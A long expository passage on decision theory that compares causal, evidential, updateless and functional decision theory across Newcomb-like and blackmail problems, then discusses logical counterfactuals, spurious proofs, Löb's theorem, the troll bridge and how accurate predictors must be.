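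Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, chooses all the answers together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a formula. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is one way that things might turn out, M(f, E) is its probability if the program implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The program finds the best mapping, f\*, before it looks at any input. When it receives X, it returns f\*(X). In the letters game it can settle on "A for 1, B for 2", and both copies collect their $10.

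Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the second idea, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as a change to the causal graphs that CDT uses. CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act. FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is her observation, V is utility, and G is a graph of dependencies, including dependencies on the results of computations. An FDT agent who sees a full transparent box intervenes on the variable for "what my procedure returns when the box is full" instead of conditioning on the box being full. The predictor's forecast depends on that variable, so when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world where the large box was probably empty from the start.

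This formula takes one observation at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a version that chooses among policies. Someone also has to supply G, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what would follow if a fixed procedure had answered differently. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski describes FDT as a deliberately loose umbrella term and UDT as the more concrete illustration of the same approach.

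### Three kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use three blackmail cases to show where each of the older theories goes wrong. In all three, the victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich by trading stocks. The blackmailer is an honest researcher who has the agent's source code and can perfectly predict its actions.

In *evidential blackmail*, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is one and then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this.

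An agent that follows EDT reasons that, given the message, paying means that there is no scandal and costs $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and costs $150 million. So it pays. The two policies look very different before any message arrives:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
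| Refuse | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The researcher cannot affect whether there is a scandal. He can only arrange for a paying agent to hear from him when there is none, and such an agent pays him $100 million 99.6% of the time. The tickle defence does not help, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out about a similar case involving termites. The correlation comes from the rule for sending the message, not from a hidden motive, so an agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays. Policy selection does help, because before the message arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about the scandal. Even an evidential theorist who compared policies would therefore refuse.

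CDT refuses to pay in this case, since paying cannot affect the scandal, but it does badly in *counterfactual blackmail*. The researcher has written a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay, so he leaves alone any agent whose policy is to refuse. CDT and EDT both pay once the virus is out, because paying then costs less than refusing. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus.

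FDT can recommend refusing blackmail even if the blackmailer predicts imperfectly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the demand is $1,000 and the damage $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, a refuser loses e × $1,000,000 on average, while a payer loses $1,000 every time. FDT therefore recommends refusing if e is below 0.1% and paying if it is higher.

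An obvious remedy is to let the agent rewrite itself. A CDT agent that knows a researcher is about to study it has good reason to become an agent that refuses blackmail, because the change will affect what the researcher finds. Likewise, a CDT program that is about to be copied and matched against its copy will rewrite itself to cooperate, since this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If CDT agents would repair themselves, perhaps their designers need not worry about which theory the agents start with.

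*Retro blackmail* is designed to show that this is not enough. The story is the same, except that the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he knows this. He predicts what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can alter that old code or what he deduces from it. If he is going to release the virus, being able to pay will save at least $50 million, and if he isn't, the rewrite is useless. So the agent declines to rewrite itself, and the researcher, having foreseen this, releases the virus. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that was sure the researcher expected it to decline would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

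In general, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself to do well in Newcomb-like problems that start after the rewrite, but the rewritten agent still does badly in those that started before it. A program that would rewrite itself to cooperate before being copied would not do so afterwards, because its copy is by then causally separate. Retro blackmail therefore calls for the second idea as well as the first. An agent that chooses for every instance of its procedure recognises that the researcher is working through the same decision it now faces, so if it resolves to refuse, his model of it does too.

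A causal theorist can fairly object that this describes what it would be good for the agent to be like, which she never disputed. Her claim is that the rewrite would achieve nothing once the agent no longer controls the code. But she can no longer call CDT's bad results a temporary problem that any sensible CDT agent would fix for itself.

### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that the predictors are accurate and work by reasoning about the agent's procedure, that the lesion involves no such reasoning, and that the EDT agent has too little self-knowledge for the tickle defence to apply.

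| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| The seller's two boxes | Buy one | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
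| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Evidential blackmail, message received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual blackmail, virus released | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Retro blackmail, offered the rewrite | Decline it | Accept it | Refuses to pay anyway | Refuses to pay anyway |

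EDT accepts the rewrite in the last row because accepting is evidence that the researcher's model accepts too. Yudkowsky and Soares include the smoking lesion only for its historical importance. They think its usual description is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers drop the problem.

CDT and FDT sometimes agree for different reasons. In evidential blackmail, CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent would say that if it had paid, the message would still have come and the money would have been wasted, which implies that the infallible researcher would have made a mistake. The FDT agent would say that if it had paid, the message would not have come.

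UDT and FDT disagree with both older theories about the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging and counterfactual blackmail. In all four, the agent can see as she acts that she would be better off doing something other than what UDT and FDT recommend.

### Losses in plain view

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory could recommend such acts. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. His example is Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation led to a prediction that she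 would take Right. The predictor left a note reporting a prediction of Right. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will ever respond to what she does.

FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb there. If the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. Let D be the dollar equivalent of burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ on average, while taking Right costs about $100, so Left is the better policy unless D exceeds $10²⁶.

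Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a more ordinary case. Someone has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and she will never be in this position again. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this advice is "insane" because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that he cannot prove this from premises that both sides accept.

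A reader objected that FDT does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. For example, if ruin would cost $100,000, FDT pays the $1 once the chance of the blackmailer mistakenly targeting someone who would refuse exceeds one in 100,000. Schwarz replied that the problem returns if the blackmailer is more reliable. He is right, and the reader's point only limits how often FDT recommends refusing.

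In his comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski defends the advice itself. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. By this standard, taking Left is an excellent policy in Bomb, since almost everyone who would take Left finds no bomb there. MacAskill's description starts after the very unlikely event has happened, so it leaves out the cases that count in Left's favour.

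Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, so UDT agrees with MacAskill. The theories conflict only if the simulation also saw a bomb. An agent who sees a bomb might then be the simulation, in which case taking Left would harm nobody and save the real agent $100. One of Schwarz's readers similarly argued that a person who receives a blackmail threat may be only hypothetical, a figure in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His reply works if the blackmailer reasons from a few notes, since nobody in the notes could wonder whether he is real, but it works less well against a simulation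 detailed enough to have the same experiences as the agent.

Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money once she is in the city, and that anyone facing two full transparent boxes should take both. So people who think the hitchhiker should pay can't use this principle to reject FDT. They need a narrower one, and the difference noted earlier between the hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging suggests a possible one. The hitchhiker is paying for something she has received, while the agent in Bomb would die for a saving she will never enjoy.

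### When are two processes running the same procedure?

The objection from known losses is to choosing before observing, while MacAskill's other main objection is to choosing for every instance. He describes two calculators that are alike except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in that country as it does here, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite there. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is correct. If he is right, nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure, or what FDT recommends.

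MacAskill also doubts that the distinction between predictors and lesions can matter as much as FDT requires. Suppose that some physical process makes people inclined to one-box and also, by a separate route, causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a second agent examines the process, sees that it will lead to one-boxing, and puts the money in the box. FDT presumably now recommends taking one box. The second agent could be more or less sophisticated, and he finds it implausible that at some point a tiny change in its make-up should reverse the right choice.

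A defender can answer the complaint about sudden reversals more easily than the one about calculators. Any theory that compares expected values has a point where a tiny change reverses its recommendation, and an agent who is unsure how far a prediction depends on her procedure can give that dependence partial weight. About the calculators, Demski admits that there is a deep indeterminacy but thinks that other theories face it too when they are applied to agents that are computer programs. He also points out that much of UDT doesn't depend on resolving it. In a game with a single player and a known structure, the description of the game already specifies which events depend on her strategy, so she only has to find the strategy with the best expected result. The hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging are all games of this kind. The complaint about calculators is therefore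 a much more serious problem for FDT's treatment of copies and of stolen source code than for policy selection.

In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, choosing for every instance has a strange result. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. A CDT agent in his place would not have children and would have a much better life.

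Readers objected that the story undermines itself. The father's existence did not depend on his own decision, so he could have had the son's reason for having children only if the grandfather had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that he had claimed only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, which can be true even if the belief is false. This avoids the contradiction but leaves open how strongly a reasonable man would hold that belief after thinking about his father's position, and FDT's advice depends on that.

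### Better by whose measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it achieve more utility. They ask whether anyone would hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter for fear that she would do worse by following it. Schwarz replies that the result depends on what one measures. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better than those who follow FDT. They also do better among people who see that the large transparent box is full, and among people who see that it is empty. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they face blackmail and how often they find a full box. An engineer choosing which kind of agent to build might well want to count these things, but would build a different kind in a world that punished followers of FDT.

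Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such worlds by restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. A game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would is intuitively unfair to FDT, even though it responds only to behaviour. Schwarz adds that defenders of each theory will interpret "depends" differently. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is also unfair, since the agent doesn't control what is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same complaint about dominance, which they say merely restates each theory's own way of comparing acts.

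Demski, replying to MacAskill, claims that UDT gets the highest expected utility as judged by the agent's own prior. MacAskill had considered this and offered a counterexample. According to her prior, someone prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she likes hummus better. The prior seems to favour avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior was always to choose whichever she turned out to like, which is now hummus. This answer is correct, and it shows that an updateless agent does not ignore what it learns.

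Demski's definition makes the claim precise but also makes it true by definition, since UDT is the rule of choosing the policy that the prior ranks highest. A critic will ask why an agent who has learned more should still defer to that ranking. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to act as though one had. They would reserve the word "rational" for a procedure that recommends its own use. Burgess and Joyce reject this and accept that what is rational can change over time.

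MacAskill would separate the question of what kind of agent to be from the question of what to do. He suggests using CDT to evaluate anything one likes, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell who cooperates. On this view, FDT answers the first question but is mistaken for an answer to the second. A defender of FDT would say that the two answers should not conflict, and that a theory needs repair if it recommends becoming an agent who acts wrongly.

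Schwarz thinks agents can get most of the practical benefits of FDT without giving up CDT. An agent too proud to give in to threats will refuse blackmail under CDT, and one who cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own will stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. One of his readers objected that this confuses what an agent wants with how she should pursue it. It also doesn't help purely selfish agents, and Schwarz grants that in a world like ours they might do better over a lifetime by following FDT.

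In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions. The post proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but explaining them by a reason to cooperate with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. This explanation suits the hitchhiker, who made a promise in the desert, but is harder to apply to Bomb, where the agent's past self never asked her for anything.

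## How can a program work out what would follow if it chose differently?

Under FDT and UDT, an agent should compare what would happen if its decision procedure returned different answers. But a deterministic program with a fixed input returns only one answer, and which one it returns is a mathematical fact about its code. Supposing that it returns another, which is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54, is called a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic is little help here, because the supposition contradicts a mathematical fact, and anything follows from a contradiction.

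The older theories have trouble here too. EDT divides by the probability of the act, so if an agent knows its own code well enough to be sure that it won't do A, the calculation for A comes to 0/0. Keeping the agent slightly unsure what it will do avoids dividing by zero but can cause other mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly choose a bad act, and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays had disturbed its hardware. Choosing the best act would then be evidence of damage, so EDT may rank the bad act first.

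CDT avoids the zero-probability problem by intervening on the act but, as in the copy dilemma, it then considers cases where identical programs return different answers. It also treats the act as a single node in the causal graph, although a real computer's output comes from many transistors. If some choices take so much computation that the machine might overheat, it is not obvious how a graph without the transistors could represent that risk.

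### Drawing the logical links

FDT intervenes on the decision procedure instead, so it needs a graph that links the procedure to everything that depends on its output. In the copy dilemma, anyone who already knows that the programs are identical can easily draw this graph. But an agent would need a general way to find its own procedure in a world made of molecules, even where someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it.

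A method that finds every exact copy of the agent's program must also handle programs that are only correlated with it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so its act should depend partly on the agent's procedure and partly on chance. Other programs, such as one that uses a rough model of the agent's behavior, may correlate with the agent's program without containing or mentioning it. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for how changing the agent's node should affect programs like these.

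### Searching for proofs

Another approach is to have the agent find the links by proving theorems. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev writes the agent and its world as two programs. The world program calls the agent program and returns a payoff, and the agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both:

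```
def world():
    small = 1000
    large = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return large if agent() == 1 else large + small
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I return *a*, the payoff is *u*", and takes the act with the highest payoff it has found. It can easily prove that returning 1 pays $1,000,000 and returning 2 pays $1,000, so it takes one box without recognising that one of the calls is a prediction.

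The agent can't return both 1 and 2, so one of these statements has a false premise. This does no harm. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't return 2. Since a false premise implies anything, it could then prove that returning 2 pays a billion dollars. It would therefore return 2 after proving that it wouldn't, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't find such a proof in time to act on it. *Controlling constant programs* (Vladimir Nesov, 2010) describes an agent of this kind as controlling a program whose output is already fixed.

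Soares and Fallenstein present a version that chooses policies, which they call proof-based UDT. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can prove that refusing to pay leads to this outcome but can't prove that paying does, so it refuses, without having to be told where its copies are.

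Their version assumes an oracle that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer could do. It also fails when payoffs are uncertain or when the agent's axioms are too weak to prove the payoffs. And it can give bad advice about other programs. Suppose a program always returns "low", for a payoff of 1, although "medium" would give 2 and "high" would give 3. Since the program provably never returns "medium", one can prove that it would get 3 if it did. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it will recommend "medium". An agent that reasons about itself avoids this error because it would act on the proof and so refute it, but this program returns "low" regardless.

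### The five-and-ten problem

Whether an agent avoids such errors about its own acts depends on how it searches. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the world's, and it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, this agent will always take the $5.

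To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the $5 bill is worth $5. The second half would be true because the agent did not take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can work this out from its own code.

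That doesn't yet show that a proof of P exists. The missing step is Löb's theorem, from 1955, which applies to systems that can express claims about their own proofs. One such system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P (if PA can prove P, then P is true) only when it also proves P. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, since it would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. In the agent's case, PA proves □P → P, so it proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true.

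Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking will not correct it, and an agent that never takes the $10 won't find out what it is worth. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger. In that post, Slepnev describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and checks them. A malicious adviser can mislead this agent with a valid proof.

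A reader of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* showed that an agent that uses probabilities can also go wrong in this way. Suppose act 1 pays $1,000 and act 2 pays $5, but the agent is 99% confident that act 1 would pay $1. It takes act 2. Because it didn't take act 1, the statement "if I take act 1, I get $1" is true. So accurate beliefs are not enough to ensure a good choice.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) derives the same mistake for an agent that may seem less artificial than the $5-or-$10 agent, which takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if a proof makes it do so. The new agent treats its acts more alike. For each act, it checks possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first one it can prove. Suppose it knows that it will check whether the $10 pays $0 before checking whether it pays $10. If it were provable that the agent takes the $5,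 it would be provable that the agent does not take the $10, and so that the $10 pays $0. The agent would find that result first and take the $5. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5, and by Löb's theorem it does. Slepnev's first agent avoids this mistake because it keeps searching and uses the highest payoff it can prove for each act.

### Playing chicken with the universe

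Nesov proposed a repair that prevents an agent from proving in advance what it will do. Before evaluating its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it immediately takes that act. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never finds such a proof, because taking the act would make the proved statement false. The agent also cannot prove that it gets $0 if it takes the $10. It can easily prove that it gets $10 if it takes the $10, so the two proofs together would show that it doesn't take the $10, which it cannot prove.

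Benson-Tilsen shows that, for each act, his kind of agent always accepts either the true payoff or the first payoff it checked. The agent is guaranteed to make the best choice only if, for every act, it first checks the highest possible payoff or an imaginary infinite one. This is equivalent to playing chicken, because any act the agent could prove it won't take would appear to have that payoff.

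He isn't satisfied with this repair, because it deliberately limits the agent's knowledge of itself, and an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any act to which it assigns probability zero, but this may ensure only that every act has at least an infinitesimal probability.

### The troll bridge

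Sam Eisenstat found a case where searching for the highest provable payoff still leads to a strange conclusion. An agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* leaves out the troll. Its agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10, and it gets 0 for crossing if PA is inconsistent. A proof from inconsistent axioms is a bad reason to cross because such axioms prove everything, including that crossing pays 10.

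Most people who study such problems think PA is consistent, so they would expect the bridge to hold. But the agent can prove the statement L, "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10, so PA proves that as well as L.
4. Together, these two results let PA prove that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, and so prove that it does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
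5. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
6. So if PA proves L, then L is true. PA can go through this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves L.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing pays 10, so the agent stays.

Demski sets out the argument at length in *Troll Bridge*, with slightly different payoffs. He doesn't blame this agent for staying, since a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency, and an agent that acts only on proof therefore can't establish that the bridge is safe. But he finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would collapse if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

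Eisenstat blames step 3, which reasons backwards from the act to its cause, a successful search. This is valid logic, but CDT requires cutting the link between the act and its cause before supposing that the agent crosses. Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in PA would both lead the agent to cross and make the bridge collapse, just as the lesion both leads people to smoke and gives them cancer.

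### Agents that weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better. If it is 99% sure that the bridge is safe, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross whenever it is more than 50% sure. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski considers an agent that maximises expected utility but plays chicken by taking any act it assigns probability zero. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

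Suppose it is provable that crossing yields 0, and suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since staying yields 5. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of zero, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields 0. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it stays, and it would stay even if a collapse were only a millionth of a unit worse than not crossing. Refusing to cross now looks like a real mistake, and the argument for refusing relies on the rule that was supposed to prevent spurious proofs.

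Experience may not help. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, considers an agent based on logical induction, a method of learning to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. This agent can learn from occasional experiments to take $10 instead of $5. But Demski argues that if the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, the agent will eventually find the Löbian proof and stop crossing, even after many safe crossings.

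This result is less secure than the earlier ones because Demski only sketches the proof. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested checking what happens if the agent starts out strongly in favour of crossing. Demski replied that a proof that crossing is bad should overwhelm that preference, but he agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check. A simpler learner that records its results without any logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

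### Disputed steps

One reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The objection is correct, but the conclusion still holds because one can first suppose that L is provable, and drop the assumption that the agent crosses before applying the theorem, as in the six steps above.

The same reader pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. In response, Demski changed the troll so that it also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He had not checked this version in detail, and a troll that must be adapted to each agent may seem unfair. He thinks the adaptation is legitimate as long as the theory's defenders would agree that the agent's reason for crossing is bad.

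Another reader objected that a real agent can find only finitely many proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Demski cited Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for limited proof searches, but acknowledged that it needs extra assumptions.

A more basic disagreement is whether the agent reasons badly at all. According to Demski, some defenders of proof-based decision theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its act controls whether PA is consistent. He grants that an agent that requires proof may be reasoning sensibly, but he thinks an agent that weighs risks can't be defended in the same way, because its only reason to consider crossing foolish is that it would itself reach that conclusion.

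He compares it to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she should choose another move. Demski later conceded that expecting further blunders can be sensible when there is independent evidence that a move is foolish. The agent at the bridge has no such evidence.

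One reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an onlooker but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the proof-seeking agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. This fits Eisenstat's diagnosis and seems to me the most plausible explanation of the error, though it doesn't give a general rule for which logical consequences an agent should ignore.

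### Attempts at a better account

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that B is a genuine consequence of supposing A if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "not A". This rule would exclude conditionals that the agent can prove only by first proving that it won't do A. Eisenstat devised his example to refute the conjecture. Even if the agent's search has a length limit, there is a short proof that crossing yields 0, while any proof that crossing yields 10 must exceed the limit. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a different version of the conjecture, but according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds at least have definite answers, though it remains open whether those answers are right.

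In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski wrote that he now considered the problem "mostly settled", although he had not yet worked out a detailed theory. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, he explains that he wants agents to learn the consequences of their acts from experience instead of deducing them. Their expectations would have to be accurate for acts they take, but could conflict with what is provable about acts they don't take. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could then keep crossing. A critic objected that this means ignoring a proof. Demski accepts this, because an agent whose expectations always agree with what it can prove will refuse to cross. He also allows that the troll bridge may be too hard a test.

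*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up a related difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for agents that must prove that their future actions will meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this difficulty. Demski and his colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent, would keep their way of making decisions over time. This is progress on whether an agent can trust its future self, but it does not by itself explain what would have followed from an act the agent rejects. Using probabilities also does not remove the difficulty at the troll bridge, where Demski's argument applies even to an agent that weighs risks.

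## How accurate must the predictor be, and does its method matter?

Logical counterfactuals matter in Newcomb's problem only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. Most statements of the problem leave this open, because they give the predictor's accuracy but not its method. Philosophers disagree even about how accurate the predictor must be.

Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above 50.05%, and Neal suspects that many people would also take one box at 60%. Philosophers who put a figure on a "highly accurate" predictor often choose 90% or 95%, but the argument from average returns works just as well at 51%, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Anyone who finds one-boxing attractive at 99% but silly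 at 51% therefore has a reason for it other than EDT's.

### Right overall, or right about each act

A predictor can be right most of the time without any skill. If 90% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every one-boxer. With this predictor, the opaque box is always empty, so EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that he first assumed the predictor must work this way, because he thought almost everyone would two-box. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the problem has no determinate solution if "accurate" means only "usually right". R must therefore be the probability of a correct forecast *given the act chosen*.

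That probability may differ between the acts. Call it R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for two-boxers. EDT then favours one box when R₁ × M > (1 − R₂) × M + k, that is, when

(R₁ + R₂) / 2 > 1/2 + k / (2M)

With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the average of the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers (R₁) and for two-boxers (R₂) exceeds 0.5005. Neal wonders whether followers of EDT would really take one box if R₁ were 0.2 and R₂ were 0.9. They would have an 80% chance of leaving with nothing. But one-boxing would raise the probability of getting the million from 10% to 20%, so its expected value under EDT would be $200,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both boxes.

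Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also think the problem is badly specified. They describe the game with Bayes nets, graphs that give the probability of each variable conditional on the variables it depends on. They argue that the two standard recommendations presuppose incompatible nets, so the paradox disappears once the net is specified. Neal describes the forecast as depending on the choice in one reading and as probabilistically independent of it in the other. Wolpert and Benford add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, and that nothing changes if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. An earlier version of the paper (2009) also treats the players' utilities as irrelevant.

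Neal answers that the second reading omits the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need that reading, because they accept that the forecast is correlated with the choice and deny only that the choice causes it. This reply seems right. The claim about timing is also hard for a causal theorist to accept, because a "prediction" made after the choice could be an effect of it, and CDT would then recommend taking one box.

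### Right about people, or right about this agent

Even if a predictor's stated accuracy holds for both one-boxers and two-boxers, it may not apply to a particular agent. Eells distinguished an agent's beliefs about a randomly selected participant from her beliefs about herself, and only her beliefs about herself should guide her decision. This is why Neal requires that the agent have no private knowledge that bears on her own chance of being predicted correctly.

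This condition is easy to violate by accident. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, a game-show predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about that. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The story seems to mock two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student could have worked out the forecast before she chose. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer that Cassandra left the opaque box empty. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing, so even under EDT she should take both.

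Suppose instead that she has just started her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and has no idea what her fellow students think. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of what they would choose, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, the evidence is again weaker, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without understanding former intelligence officers.

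Such doubts lend some support to Nozick's demand for near-certainty. An agent can fairly easily believe she is among the 10% of people a predictor gets wrong, but believing she is among the 0.01% is much harder.

On Eells's version of the tickle defence, the agent's choice would be no evidence of the forecast. Neal replies that this defence works in Newcomb's Problem only if every participant is perfectly rational. They would then all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill. In a real Newcomb problem, much of the predictor's skill lies in foreseeing how well each participant will reason.

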